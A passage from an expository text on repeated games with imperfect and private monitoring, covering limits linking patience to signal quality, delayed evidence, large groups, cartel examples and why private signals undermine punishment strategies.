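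The theorem applies equally to the first and last rows, but in the last row each payment equals what a thousand rounds of cooperation bring in, and honest players would owe one every ten rounds on average. Players who were short of funds or disliked risk might not accept this arrangement. The theorem also does not cover the earlier case of players who interact more often but learn less each time.

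### When players don't know how noisy the signal is

Players have to know p and q to set the right payment. In a new partnership, they may know that effort improves results without knowing how often honest effort fails.

In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) studied games in which one of a finite number of states holds throughout and the players do not know which. The state can affect the signal's probabilities and the payoffs. They looked for strategies that form a perfect public equilibrium in every state, so a player's beliefs about the state never affect what it should do. The players can still learn about the state. For example, they might play one way after signals typical of one state and another way after signals typical of a different state.

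A folk theorem holds here too, but under stronger conditions on the signal. The signal must meet the two earlier rank conditions in every state. It must also reveal the state even if one player deviates, a condition Fudenberg and Yamamoto call statewise full rank. For two players with two actions each, the signal needs four possible values instead of three. They also proved a version with a weaker condition for payoffs better than those of a one-round equilibrium, where three values can be enough.

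Two of their examples show how much the details matter. In both, two partners choose high or low effort and see one of three outcomes. In the first, one partner's effort affects the outcomes differently from the other's. These effects are swapped between the two states, and the partners do not know which state they are in. If the two effects differ in a suitable way, patient partners can get close to the efficient payoffs.

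In the second example, the partners know how productive A is, but B's effort may have its full effect or only a fraction of it, say half. Fudenberg and Yamamoto proved that payoffs stay below the efficient level no matter how patient the partners are, although the folk theorem would hold if they knew how productive B is. A less productive B who always works hard produces the same outcomes as a more productive B who works hard half the time. If the partners excuse those outcomes, a productive B can shirk, but if they punish them, an unproductive B is punished despite working hard.

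This failure applies only to strategies that are in equilibrium in every state. Players willing to rely on their beliefs about the state might do better, and Fudenberg and Yamamoto acknowledge that their restriction is less convincing where equilibria based on such beliefs exist.

Another way to model the uncertainty is to require that the incentives hold for every signal distribution close to the assumed one. *Folk Theorems, Second Version* shows that efficiency and incentives are then no longer compatible. The requirement is severe because it allows for every small error in the players' estimates at once, whereas Fudenberg and Yamamoto's players only have to distinguish among finitely many possibilities. Still, real players' estimates of p and q would always be slightly wrong, so the result seriously challenges equilibria that depend on exact probabilities.

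### Agreeing on a strategy

The players must also agree on which equilibrium they are playing, and there are many ways to share the gains from cooperation. If A believes that a mark against A lowers A's payoff by 2 and B believes that it lowers it by 5, they will soon disagree about who owes what. Wolitzky notes that analyses sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists.

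Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, proved that, under full rank, players can achieve essentially the same payoffs with strategies that look back only a limited number of rounds. Such strategies are simpler to carry out, but players still have to find them, because the 1994 theorem establishes that suitable strategies exist without specifying them.

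Capitaine and colleagues wanted strategies that players could use in practice when they have agreed to randomise and see only each other's resulting actions. Suppose two agents agree that each will check their shared work in a random 30% of rounds. If one makes no checks for five rounds, it may be shirking, but an honest agent would do the same about 17% of the time.

The noise therefore comes entirely from the players' own randomising. If they had agreed to cooperate in every round, a single defection would prove, without any test, that somebody had cheated. The results do not cover players who observe each other's actions imperfectly.

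In both versions of the strategy, the players test whether each player's record fits the agreed proportions. If any player fails, they all switch permanently to a one-round equilibrium.

In the continuous version, the players keep a running score for each player. Every round, they estimate the probability of the player's latest action from that player's own record, divide it by the action's probability under the agreement, and multiply the score by the result. An honest player's score has no tendency to grow, but the score of a player who uses different proportions eventually grows. With two players and a punishment threshold of 20, the chance that honest players trigger punishment at any point in the infinite game is at most 10%.

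This version protects only against a player who switches to different proportions and then sticks to them. The equilibrium is also Nash but not subgame perfect, because a player with a long clean record can cheat for some time before its score reflects the cheating.

Detection can also be slow. Capitaine and colleagues give an upper limit on the average time it takes. For a player whose probabilities are off by 0.1, with the same 10% limit on false alarms, the first term of their formula alone comes to about 2,300 rounds. Giving even half weight to payoffs that far ahead would require a δ of about 0.9997. These are worst-case guarantees, and the test may well work faster in practice.

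In the batch version, the players divide the game into blocks and, at the end of each block, compare each player's proportions with the agreed ones. Since each block starts over, nobody can build up a good record and then exploit it. This version handles any kind of deviation, and it is approximately subgame perfect after all but a small fraction of histories. A player can still gain a little by taking its most profitable actions early in the block.

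The batch version has no lifetime limit on false alarms. If the agreed actions are random, honest players will eventually fail a test by chance and then punish each other forever. Capitaine and colleagues show that this usually happens so late that it barely lowers the players' discounted payoffs, but they suggest the continuous version for players who dislike risk or care about fairness.

For two players with two actions each and payoffs from 0 to 1, Capitaine and colleagues' formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds if the players want to come within 10% of their target. They would also need a δ within about six billionths of 1. A less cautious proof might lower these numbers, but an explicit guarantee can require great patience even when every action is visible.

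## How precise and how prompt monitoring must be

In the folk theorem for noisy signals, we take the signal as given and ask how patient the players have to be. We can also take their patience as given and ask how good the signal has to be. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a simple limit connecting patience and signal quality that holds in every equilibrium, for both private and public signals.

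### A limit on incentives

For any equilibrium, and any way in which a player could deviate from it,

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less, as they do in the players' payoffs.

The gain is how much the deviation would add to the player's average payoff per round if nobody responded to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gains 1 in each round in which it should have cooperated, so its average gain is the share of such rounds.

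Detectability measures how far the deviation shifts the distribution of signals, using the chi-squared divergence. To calculate it, we square the change in each signal's probability, divide by that signal's probability when nobody deviates, and sum over all possible signals. For a signal that is good with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, detectability is (p−q)²/[p(1−p)].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, detectability is 1.78. Raising q to 0.85 cuts the difference between p and q to an eighth of its previous value and detectability to a sixty-fourth, or 0.028. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.94, the difference is again 5 percentage points, but detectability is 0.25 because honest players produce so few bad signals.

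Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies from round to round when nobody deviates. If players cooperated in every round, they would always get 1, so the variance would be 0 and the gain from deviating would have to be 0. Levin's argument against exact efficiency led to the same conclusion.

A player's patience can be measured by 1/(1−δ), which is roughly the number of rounds ahead that the player cares about. If it rises a hundredfold, the limit on incentives rises only tenfold. Earlier limits, which considered the players' incentives after one history at a time, would rise a hundredfold.

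To cover private signals, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the result for an imaginary game in which the players see no signals, and a neutral mediator sees them all and privately tells each player what to do. Players can achieve anything in equilibrium with this mediator that they could achieve by seeing the signals themselves, so a limit on the mediated game also applies when players see the signals, whether publicly or privately.

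The proof assumes that every signal can occur whatever the players do. If some signal could occur only when a player defects, it would be conclusive evidence of defection, and detectability would be infinite.

### Why the limit holds

Suppose a player considers deviating in some round. It would gain now, so in equilibrium it must expect a worse future, and the only reason its future would be worse is that the deviation changes the chances of the signals. The expected loss is large only if the deviation shifts the signals a lot and the player's promised payoff differs a lot between signals. More exactly, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss is at most the square root of detectability times the variance of the promised payoff. The variance of promised payoffs must therefore be at least

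[(1−δ)/δ]² × gain²/detectability.

Players also have to keep these promises, so if a player's promised payoff is higher after one signal than another, the difference must eventually appear in the payoffs it actually receives. Sugaya and Wolitzky follow the variance from each round to the next and add it up. The variation the incentives require cannot exceed the variation in the payoffs players receive. One factor of 1−δ cancels in this sum, which leaves δ/(1−δ) under the square root instead of its square. Finally, Jensen's inequality turns the sum over rounds into a statement about averages.

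A periodic review shows where the square root comes from. At δ = 0.99, players have to review each other's records about every 100 rounds for the verdict to matter much to them. If a tenth of honest signals are bad, the number of bad signals in 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 3, and one extra bad signal changes the verdict at most about 13% of the time. With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation is 30 and one extra bad signal changes the verdict at most about 1.3% of the time. The stakes are a hundred times as high, but a single defection is a tenth as likely to change the verdict.

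### The limit in the prisoner's dilemma

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their result to the prisoner's dilemma used here. Each player's action produces a separate signal, which is correct with probability π. At π = 1/2 the signal is worthless. The detectability of defection is (2π−1)²/[π(1−π)], and it is convenient to define

K = [δ/(1−δ)] × (2π−1)²/[π(1−π)].

The share of rounds in which each player cooperates is then at most K times the variance of its payoff.

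In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The players' average payoff w is therefore equal to the average share of rounds in which they cooperate. Adding the two players' inequalities gives

2w ≤ K × (A's payoff variance + B's payoff variance).

To find the largest possible variances, we can add up the squares of both players' payoffs. These come to 2 in a round of mutual cooperation, 5 if one player defects, and 0 if both do. For a given w, at most a share 2(1−w) of rounds can have a lone defector, so the squares average at most 2w + 8(1−w). Subtracting the squares of the average payoffs, which come to at least 2w², leaves 2(1−w)(4+w). This is at most 10(1−w), so

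w ≤ 5K(1−w), which gives w ≤ 5K/(1+5K).

The paper's own simplified formula for this example drops a term, so it gives slightly different numbers.

| Chance that a signal is correct (π) | Detectability | Highest average payoff at δ = 0.99 | Highest average payoff at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 0.9997 | 0.99997 |
| 0.55 | 0.040 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.51 | 0.0016 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Even the 0.44 is too generous. In every round, the two squared payoffs add up to at most five times the number of players who cooperate. The variances therefore add up to less than 10w whenever there is any cooperation, so the inequality can then hold only if K is above 1/5. At δ = 0.99 and π = 0.51, K is 0.16, so the players cannot cooperate in any equilibrium. With the same π, they would need δ above about 0.992.

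This condition also shows that players can cooperate at a lower δ if they can pay each other money. When a defection adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a bad signal, players need a δ of at least 0.990 with the monetary payments described earlier, and at least 0.994 if they can reward each other only through later rounds of the game. When a defection adds 0.1 points, they need at least 0.999 and 0.99994, respectively. Money lets payoffs vary as widely as the incentives require, whereas a round of the prisoner's dilemma always pays between −1 and 2.

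### Ceilings and what players can reach

These figures are ceilings, not predictions. A ceiling of 0.95 doesn't mean that any equilibrium gives 0.95.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse for public signals that contain a separate, independent indication of each player's action. If detectability is large enough relative to 1−δ, and no signal is too rare relative to 1−δ, players can sustain any feasible payoffs that improve on the one-round equilibrium, except those very close to the edge of the feasible set. The same threshold for the ratio of detectability to 1−δ works for all such signals, whereas in the folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin the patience required can depend on the particular signal in any way. We can therefore compare a noisy signal and patient players with a clear signal and less patient ones.

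A wide gap remains between the necessary conditions for cooperation and those known to be sufficient. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that players can get 0.9 each if detectability is at least about 340 times 1−δ. The ceiling derived above rules out 0.9 only if detectability is below about 1.8 times 1−δ. Some of the gap arises because this general ceiling ignores most details of the game. The ceiling also poorly describes how payoffs approach full efficiency. With a fixed public signal, 1−δ must fall roughly a hundredfold to close nine tenths of the remaining distance to the best feasible payoffs, and private strategies cannot speed this up much.

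For private signals the limit is probably even looser, because the imaginary mediator sees every signal without relying on anyone's report. Sugaya and Wolitzky also give a tighter limit for a mediator who depends on the players' reports, in which case a deviating player can lie about its signal as well.

How precise and prompt monitoring must be also depends on how robust the equilibrium has to be. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires the same strategies to remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor δ, so that players need not know δ exactly. If the players' signals are private and independent of each other given their actions, the only strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets this requirement is to defect in every round, however patient the players are.

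### Evidence that arrives late

So far, each round's signal has arrived before the next round. Suppose instead that players see each other's actions without error, but L rounds late. With L = 0 they see a defection in time to respond in the next round, as under ordinary perfect monitoring.

A player who defects can expect L+1 rounds before the other responds. It may as well defect in all of them, because the first defection has already made punishment certain. It gets 2 in each of these rounds and 0 afterwards, for an average payoff of 2(1−δ^(L+1)). Permanent punishment deters this if the result is at most 1, or

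δ^(L+1) ≥ 1/2.

The longest delay that meets this condition is 5 rounds at δ = 0.9, 12 at δ = 0.95 and 67 at δ = 0.99. As before, a harsher punishment would not help.

The evidence has to arrive before the player's weight on the future has fallen by half. If a player gives next year half the weight of this year, the evidence has to arrive within about a year, whether the players meet monthly or daily. More rounds per year raise each round's δ, but they also put more rounds between a defection and its discovery.

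A fixed delay in monitoring does not prevent sufficiently patient players from cooperating. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) proves a folk theorem for exact observations that arrive late, even if the delay differs from one pair of players to another. An example in the paper shows that the delay can eliminate some equilibria when players are less patient.

When reports arrive after unpredictable delays, A may receive one before B does and start a punishment that B mistakes for a defection. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) addresses this by having players wait to respond until everyone has probably received the relevant signals. For example, if a report has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, players who wait 21 rounds will have it 99% of the time.

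Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers prove folk theorems for two settings with delayed signals. In one, signals are almost perfect when they arrive, but some never do. In the other, players receive noisy public signals with a lag and can exchange messages after each round. Some private information remains in both settings because a signal can always take unusually long to arrive, so the proofs have to show that this small amount does not undo the players' incentives. Waiting for signals also requires players to be more patient, as any other delay does.

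### Holding back noisy evidence

When signals are noisy, delaying them can make more cooperation possible. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a partnership: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between the partners' decisions, and shorter waits before they learn what has happened. Under perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce them once the rate is low.

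In the two-signal game with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, symmetric punishment after each bad signal lowers honest players' payoffs by 0.25 per round. In a variant, the players learn their signals only at the end of each two-round block and punish only if both were bad.

Honest players get two bad signals, which trigger punishment, in 1% of two-round blocks. A single defection raises that chance to 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, an increase of 0.04. The punishment must therefore take away 1/0.04 = 25 rounds' payoff to cancel the defector's gain of 1. This also deters two defections in the same block, which gain 2 but raise the chance of punishment to 25%. Honest players lose 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 per block, or about 0.125 per round.

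| Rounds in a block | Loss to false alarms per round | Punishment needed, in rounds' payoff | Approximate lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 25 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 250 | 0.996 |

Each extra round spreads the same loss of 0.25 over a longer block, but also makes the necessary punishment ten times as large. Since a punishment can take away no more than the future gains from cooperation, only very patient players can use long blocks.

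The scheme depends on the players not seeing the signals early. If they saw a good signal in the first round, they would know that the block could not end in punishment, and both would defect in the second round. A record shared at the end of the week could therefore support more cooperation than a live feed of the same information.

This is consistent with the limit on L, which was calculated for exact evidence. There were no false alarms to reduce in that case, so waiting only gave the defector more time. When the evidence is noisy, waiting also makes the test more accurate, and the players have to weigh that gain against the delay in punishment.

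### Why faster interaction need not help

Players who interact more often can respond sooner and gain less from each defection, which makes cooperation easier if monitoring is perfect. But when signals are noisy, a shorter round usually also provides less evidence of whether someone defected.

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies two firms that sell the same product and see only a noisy price. It shows that collusion becomes impossible as the firms adjust their output more and more often, provided that noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and that the price depends only on total output.

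Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma watch a normally distributed index, and a defection lowers it by one standard deviation. They could keep half the gains from cooperation by punishing both equally whenever the index falls more than about 0.9 standard deviations below average. Each punishment would have to take away about three rounds' payoff.

If each round is divided into 100 shorter ones, a defection lasting one short round has a hundredth of the effect, but the noise falls only to a tenth, so the index moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. To keep half the gains, the players would have to punish only readings about 11 standard deviations below average, with each punishment worth more than 10²⁷ short rounds. They would need punishments worth more than 10¹¹ short rounds just to keep false alarms from costing them more than they gained by cooperating. But the future they care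 about contains only 100 times as many rounds as before.

Adding up the readings and testing the total every 100 rounds would work if the players could not see the readings or could not change their actions in between. But firms that watch the price continuously will react to it. Each can safely overproduce after a run of high prices, and after a run of low ones each would like the other to bear the cost of raising the price again. Sannikov and Skrzypacz identify this second temptation as the reason flexibility hurts the firms, since a single decision-maker would benefit from flexibility.

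In their model, monetary payments don't make collusion possible either, because a payment that gives one firm the right incentive distorts the other's. The result also holds when firms can easily tell from the price whether they are colluding overall. Knowing that the cartel is failing doesn't let its members identify who is responsible or reliably test what each did in the last hour.

Rounds of intermediate length are best for collusion. If rounds are very long, a firm can gain a lot before its rival responds, and if they are very short, each one provides too little evidence. If round length stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can come close to full collusion.

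In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested how flexibility affects collusion in a laboratory market with noisy prices, varying how long players had to wait before changing output. They found that flexibility no longer helped players collude when monitoring was imperfect.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate their argument with the lysine cartel, whose members made an amino acid for animal feed. The cartel first set a target price and watched whether the market reached it. When prices stayed low, European executives blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was overproducing, but they could not prove it from the price. The members then had their trade association collect each firm's output every month, and any firm that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. This gave them a separate signal about each firm, based on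 a month of output, and a way to compensate one another without a price war. The railway cartel that inspired Green and Porter's model also collected its members' individual market shares.

Shorter rounds harm cooperation much less when there is a separate signal about each player. Halving the length of a round roughly halves both its detectability and 1−δ, so the ratio in Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit stays about the same. Their earlier draft, *Informational Requirements for Cooperation* (2022), works this out for the case where news about each player arrives as occasional separate events.

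Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that cooperation collapses when players act frequently and the only news is an occasional good event. In a very short round, good news almost never arrives even if everyone cooperates, so its absence is weak evidence of defection. Their result concerns symmetric strategies and a single signal about both players. If the occasional event is bad news, players can punish when it arrives, and limited cooperation survives.

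### Larger groups

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever anyone in a group defects. If nobody makes mistakes, the alarm can support cooperation in a group of any size, because each member knows that its own defection would set it off. But suppose each member accidentally defects in 5% of rounds. With two members, the alarm sounds in about 10% of rounds when everyone is trying to cooperate. With 100 members, it sounds in more than 99%, so a deliberate defection makes almost no difference to the chance that it sounds.

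Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study groups in which members' accidents are independent. They measure the signal by its channel capacity C, the most that the signal could be expected to reduce uncertainty about all the members' individual outcomes. An alarm that is either on or off has a capacity of at most one bit, however large the group.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation among N members fails when the discount rate 1−δ is much larger than C/N, the capacity per member. The members then behave, on average, almost as they would in a single round.

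The proof builds on the 2023 limit. Because accidents are independent, the information that the signal carries about each member's outcome, summed across all N members, is at most C, so the average per member is at most C/N. If the signal carries little information about a member's outcome, that member's defections have little effect on the signal, so detectability is low.

If the members of a group watch a single signal, such as a market price, that stays equally informative as the group grows, their horizon of 1/(1−δ) rounds has to grow at least in proportion to the group's size, N, to sustain cooperation. A group with separate information about each member avoids this problem. For example, eBay's ratings carry more total information as the number of sellers rises.

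The result concerns the average member, so it does not rule out cooperation that depends on only a few people. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, monitoring the seller is enough.

The group also doesn't have to watch everyone all the time. It can audit each member at random with a small probability and publish what it finds. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for this arrangement if 1−δ is small compared with C/(N log N). This condition is stricter than the necessary one by a factor of only log N, which is about 7 for a group of 1,000.

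Whether the group punishes only the suspected member or everyone matters much more than how well it monitors. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that collective punishment can support cooperation only if 1/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor, grows almost exponentially with the size of the group. This requirement holds even if the group sees every member's outcome perfectly.

Suppose 100 players each produce a separate signal that is bad 10% of the time after cooperation and 50% of the time after defection. As before, each player gains 1 per round when everyone cooperates and 1 more by defecting. The best collective rule is to punish everyone when the number of bad signals reaches some threshold. When everyone cooperates, the group produces about ten bad signals per round. If the threshold is not far above ten, one defection seldom changes whether the group is punished, and the group loses more to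 false alarms than it gains by cooperating.

The group starts to benefit only at a threshold of 33. Honest members reach it about once in three billion rounds, and the punishment has to take about three billion rounds' payoff from each of them. If the group instead makes each member with a bad signal compensate the others, a transfer of 2.5 rounds' payoff is enough, as it was with two players.

Large groups that cooperate in practice seem to punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each producer's sales and can search rule-breakers' premises, seize their syrup, fine them and eventually take their farms. Fear of a price war does not seem to be what keeps its members in line.

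## Why private signals undo ordinary punishment

When a cartel's market price falls below the trigger, all the firms start punishing at the same time, because each knows the others have seen the same price. Private signals remove this shared cue. If A gets a bad signal about B and starts to defect, B may have seen nothing wrong and mistake A's punishment for cheating. A also can't tell whether B is still cooperating or has begun to punish A for something A never did. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of these games to this lack of common information.

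Some private noise is hard to avoid. Sekiguchi (2000) points out in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that players who sometimes misperceive each other's actions already have private signals, since nobody can see another player's mistake. Ordinary punishment can fail no matter how rare these mistakes are.

### A bad signal that nobody acts on

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma adopt permanent punishment. After each round, each player privately observes the other's move but misreads it with probability 0.1. Their errors are independent, and they learn nothing more from their payoffs.

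The threat would work if both players carried it out. At δ = 0.9, a player who followed the strategy would average about 0.40, and one who defected from the start would average 0.22.

If A receives a bad signal in round one, A knows it is an error, because B's strategy was to cooperate in that round. To decide what to do next, A needs to know what B saw. Since A cooperated, B saw a good signal with probability 0.9, whichever signal A received. A's own signal therefore does not help A predict what B will do.

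Since A expects the same behaviour from B after a good signal as after a bad one, the same plan must be best in both cases. Permanent punishment requires A to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, and A cannot strictly prefer to do both. At δ = 0.9, A would rather cooperate, because starting the strategy afresh in round two gives A an average of 0.35 from then on, while defecting forever gives 0.20. A therefore ignores the bad signal, and B would do the same. But then a player who defects in round one gains 1 and loses nothing, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

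Jehiel and Samuelson (2021) describe the failure in similar terms in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*. A player who sees signs of an early defection still believes that the other player cooperated and attributes the signs to noise, which leaves the other player free to defect.

More accurate signals don't help. Even if each player made only one error in a million rounds, a bad signal would leave A almost certain that B had seen a good one. Starting punishment later doesn't help either. If nobody acts on the round-one signals, each player again knows in round two what the other is supposed to do, so the same argument applies.

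Punishment can still work with private signals in two cases. In the first, a player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it can base its choice on its signal. Many of the strategies that restore cooperation rely on such indifference. In the second, some bad signals cannot be mistakes. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) studies two firms that each receive a separate noisy price, where the noise never exceeds a fixed limit. A price outside the normal range therefore proves that the other firm overproduced. The firm that saw it raises its own output in the next period, which alerts its rival, and the punishment begins. If the noise is small enough, the firms can collude fully at the same discount factors as under perfect monitoring.

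### Beliefs after the second round

If both players acted on their first signals, A's second signal would be informative, because B might by then have a reason to defect.

| A's signals in rounds one and two | Chance that B cooperates in round three |
|---|---|
| Good, good | 0.89 |
| Good, bad | 0.45 |
| Bad, good | 0.10 |
| Bad, bad | 0.05 |

In the second row, the bad signal has two equally likely explanations. Either B misread A in round one and started punishing, which A saw correctly (probability 0.1 × 0.9), or B cooperated and A misread it (0.9 × 0.1). So there is a 50% chance that B cooperated in round two. B continues cooperating only if it also saw a good signal in that round, which lowers the chance to 0.45. In the last two rows, A defected in round two, so B probably noticed.

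A's best action therefore depends on its own past actions and signals, and on what it thinks B inferred from signals A never saw. A may need a different belief after each possible sequence of signals. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, note that even tit-for-tat would require checking the players' incentives after infinitely many histories.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method for public signals relies on both players knowing from the signal which promised future payoffs now apply. With private signals, player A's future payoff depends on what player B saw, so A can't determine it from its own signal alone. The rest of the game also differs from the original game, because the players enter it with different but related information.

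Phelan and Skrzypacz describe the play that follows as a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a private cue, here their own private history, and the cues are statistically related. Following Kandori, they add that these histories become more complex as the game goes on. The method for public signals no longer applies, because the future payoffs that players can be promised change from round to round.

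One can still check a strategy if it has only a few modes, such as "cooperating" and "punishing". A then needs a belief only about B's current mode, and Phelan and Skrzypacz show that it is enough to test the most extreme beliefs A could hold in each of its own modes. In their example of firms that set prices secretly, one-period price wars withstand private signals better than two-period ones. But this method only tests strategies that somebody has already proposed. Kandori (2008) explained in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that nobody had a complete description of the equilibria of these games, so nobody knew how much cooperation was possible in general.

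### What the negative results assume

The equal-belief argument goes back to Matsushima's *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). In the paper's example, players discount the future and monitor each other almost perfectly, but their signals are uncorrelated. The only "reasonable" equilibrium without randomising is then to repeat the one-round equilibrium forever.

The word "reasonable" matters, though later summaries sometimes drop it. In *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, Matsushima (2001) proved a folk theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, in which the players do not randomise and their signals can be quite inaccurate. Independence and the absence of randomising therefore do not rule out all cooperation, only cooperation in which players strictly prefer to punish after a bad first signal and to cooperate after a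 good one.

*On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) instead restricts players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to trigger strategies, in which a player who starts defecting never cooperates again. If the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in these strategies gives them close to their minimax payoffs, which are 0 in the game used here. Permanent punishment also did badly for very patient players when signals were public. Compte's result leaves open what players could achieve with strategies that let them return to cooperation after defecting.

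Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, does not restrict players to trigger strategies or forbid them to randomise. The theorem makes three other assumptions:

- Each player has infinitely many possible signals, and they shade into one another. However we divide them into two groups, some signal in one group leads to almost the same beliefs about the other players as some signal in the other.
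- In each round, a player sorts the past into finitely many categories and behaves the same way from then on after any two histories in the same category.
- Small random events change how much each player likes each action. They are independent across players and rounds.

Under these assumptions, the players do no better than repeat one-round equilibria, whatever their discount factor.

Suppose A rates B's conduct on a very fine scale and punishes any rating below 50. Ratings just above and just below 50 give A almost the same beliefs about B, and so almost the same reasons to defect. Because of the random events, A's probability of defecting changes smoothly with its beliefs and cannot jump at 50. But A treats all ratings on the same side of 50 alike, so the probability must be the same on both sides, and A therefore ignores the rating.

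Pęski shows that the result fails if any of the three assumptions is dropped. The second assumption is mild because it excludes only players who distinguish infinitely many pasts. The first excludes some important cases, including public signals and, usually, independent signals, so the theorem complements Matsushima's example but does not generalise it.

### Errors that coincide

Accuracy is about how well A's signal tracks what B did. To punish together, the players also need to know what the other saw, and that depends on whether their errors coincide. Here are two ways in which false alarms could arise when both players cooperate:

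| | Both see good | Only A sees bad | Only B sees bad | Both see bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Correlated errors** | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In both rows, each player has a false alarm 10% of the time. But if A has one, the chance that B has one too is 10% in the first row and 90% in the second.

Mailath's *Repeated Games* (2005) shows the consequences in a two-round example based on work by Bhaskar and van Damme. The players first play a prisoner's dilemma, then a game in which they get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. They agree to choose G after a good signal and B after a bad one, so that defecting in the first round puts the better outcome at risk.

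Suppose A gets a bad signal after both have cooperated. With the independent errors in the table, A expects 2.7 from choosing G and 0.1 from punishing. With the correlated errors, A expects 0.3 from G and 0.9 from punishing, so A punishes, and the agreement deters defection if defecting makes bad signals about 50 percentage points more likely. Bhaskar and van Damme found that, with independent errors, players who do not randomise always defect in the first round, no matter how accurate the signals are.

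More accurate independent signals make joint punishment harder. If each signal is wrong one time in a thousand, a player who gets a false alarm is 99.9% sure that the other player did not get one.

Whether errors coincide depends on their source. Weak demand lowers every firm's sales, so firms that judge each other by their own sales will tend to become suspicious at the same time. If customers merely drift between two of Stigler's sellers, one gains the sales the other loses, so their errors run in opposite directions. Two AI agents that rely on the same faulty log would often make the same mistake. They would be less likely to do so if each inspected its own sample of the other's work.

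### Nearly public signals and short memories

If errors coincide closely enough, players can keep some of the strategies that work with public signals. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) generalises a result from their 2002 paper about which strategies survive. They call monitoring almost public if players can translate their private signals into values of some public signal and almost always arrive at the same value. For example, after any signal that translates into "bad", a player must be nearly certain that the others' signals do too.

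Levin's strategy, in which players respond only to the latest signal, was an equilibrium at δ = 0.95 when that signal was public. If each player instead independently misreads the signal 1% of the time, a player who gets a bad reading after mutual cooperation still believes with probability 0.91 that the other player got one too. After a good reading, a player is always at least 95% sure that the other's was good. Calculating the payoffs shows that following the strategy is still best after every history.

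The strategy fails when the misreading rate reaches 3%. At that rate, a player's action has so little effect on the other's response that the player does better by defecting, even against a partner who is certain to be cooperating.

Permanent punishment fails even at a 1% misreading rate. Suppose A gets a bad reading in round one and starts defecting, as the strategy requires. There is a 9% chance that B had a good reading and is still cooperating. A will see good readings about half the time if B is still cooperating, but only about a fifth of the time if B is defecting. After three good readings in a row, A puts the probability that B never started punishing at 0.57, and would do better to cooperate again than to defect forever. If misreadings are rarer, the same thing happens after a longer run of good readings.

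Mailath shows that this depends on the signal. If good readings were at least as common when both defect as when only one does, a run of good readings would not be evidence that B was still cooperating, and permanent punishment would remain a Nash equilibrium.

Mailath and Morris prove that every strategy that depends only on the last few signals remains an equilibrium when the signals become slightly private, provided that players strictly preferred to follow it when the signals were public. Any disagreement between the players disappears once those signals have passed. Strategies with longer memories typically fail if the private signals are varied enough, because some sequence of signals will convince a player that the others are in a different mode. These results apply to given strategies, so they do not show how much cooperation is possible overall.

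Players with short memories can still cooperate a great deal if their signals are accurate. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, proved that these players can achieve essentially all the payoffs in the perfect-monitoring folk theorem, replacing a flawed proof in the 2002 paper. In their strategies, players use their actions in regular, set-aside rounds to announce whether to cooperate or punish next, so nobody has to remember anything older. The same strategies work with private signals that are almost perfect and highly correlated. Short memories can do more harm when public signals are noisy. Cole and Kocherlakota found versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which short memories eliminate most of what symmetric strategies could otherwise achieve.

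These results are consistent with Pęski's theorem because they require players to be nearly certain of each other's readings after every signal they can interpret. With infinitely many signals, monitoring can be almost public on average and still include rare signals revealing that the other player misread the situation.

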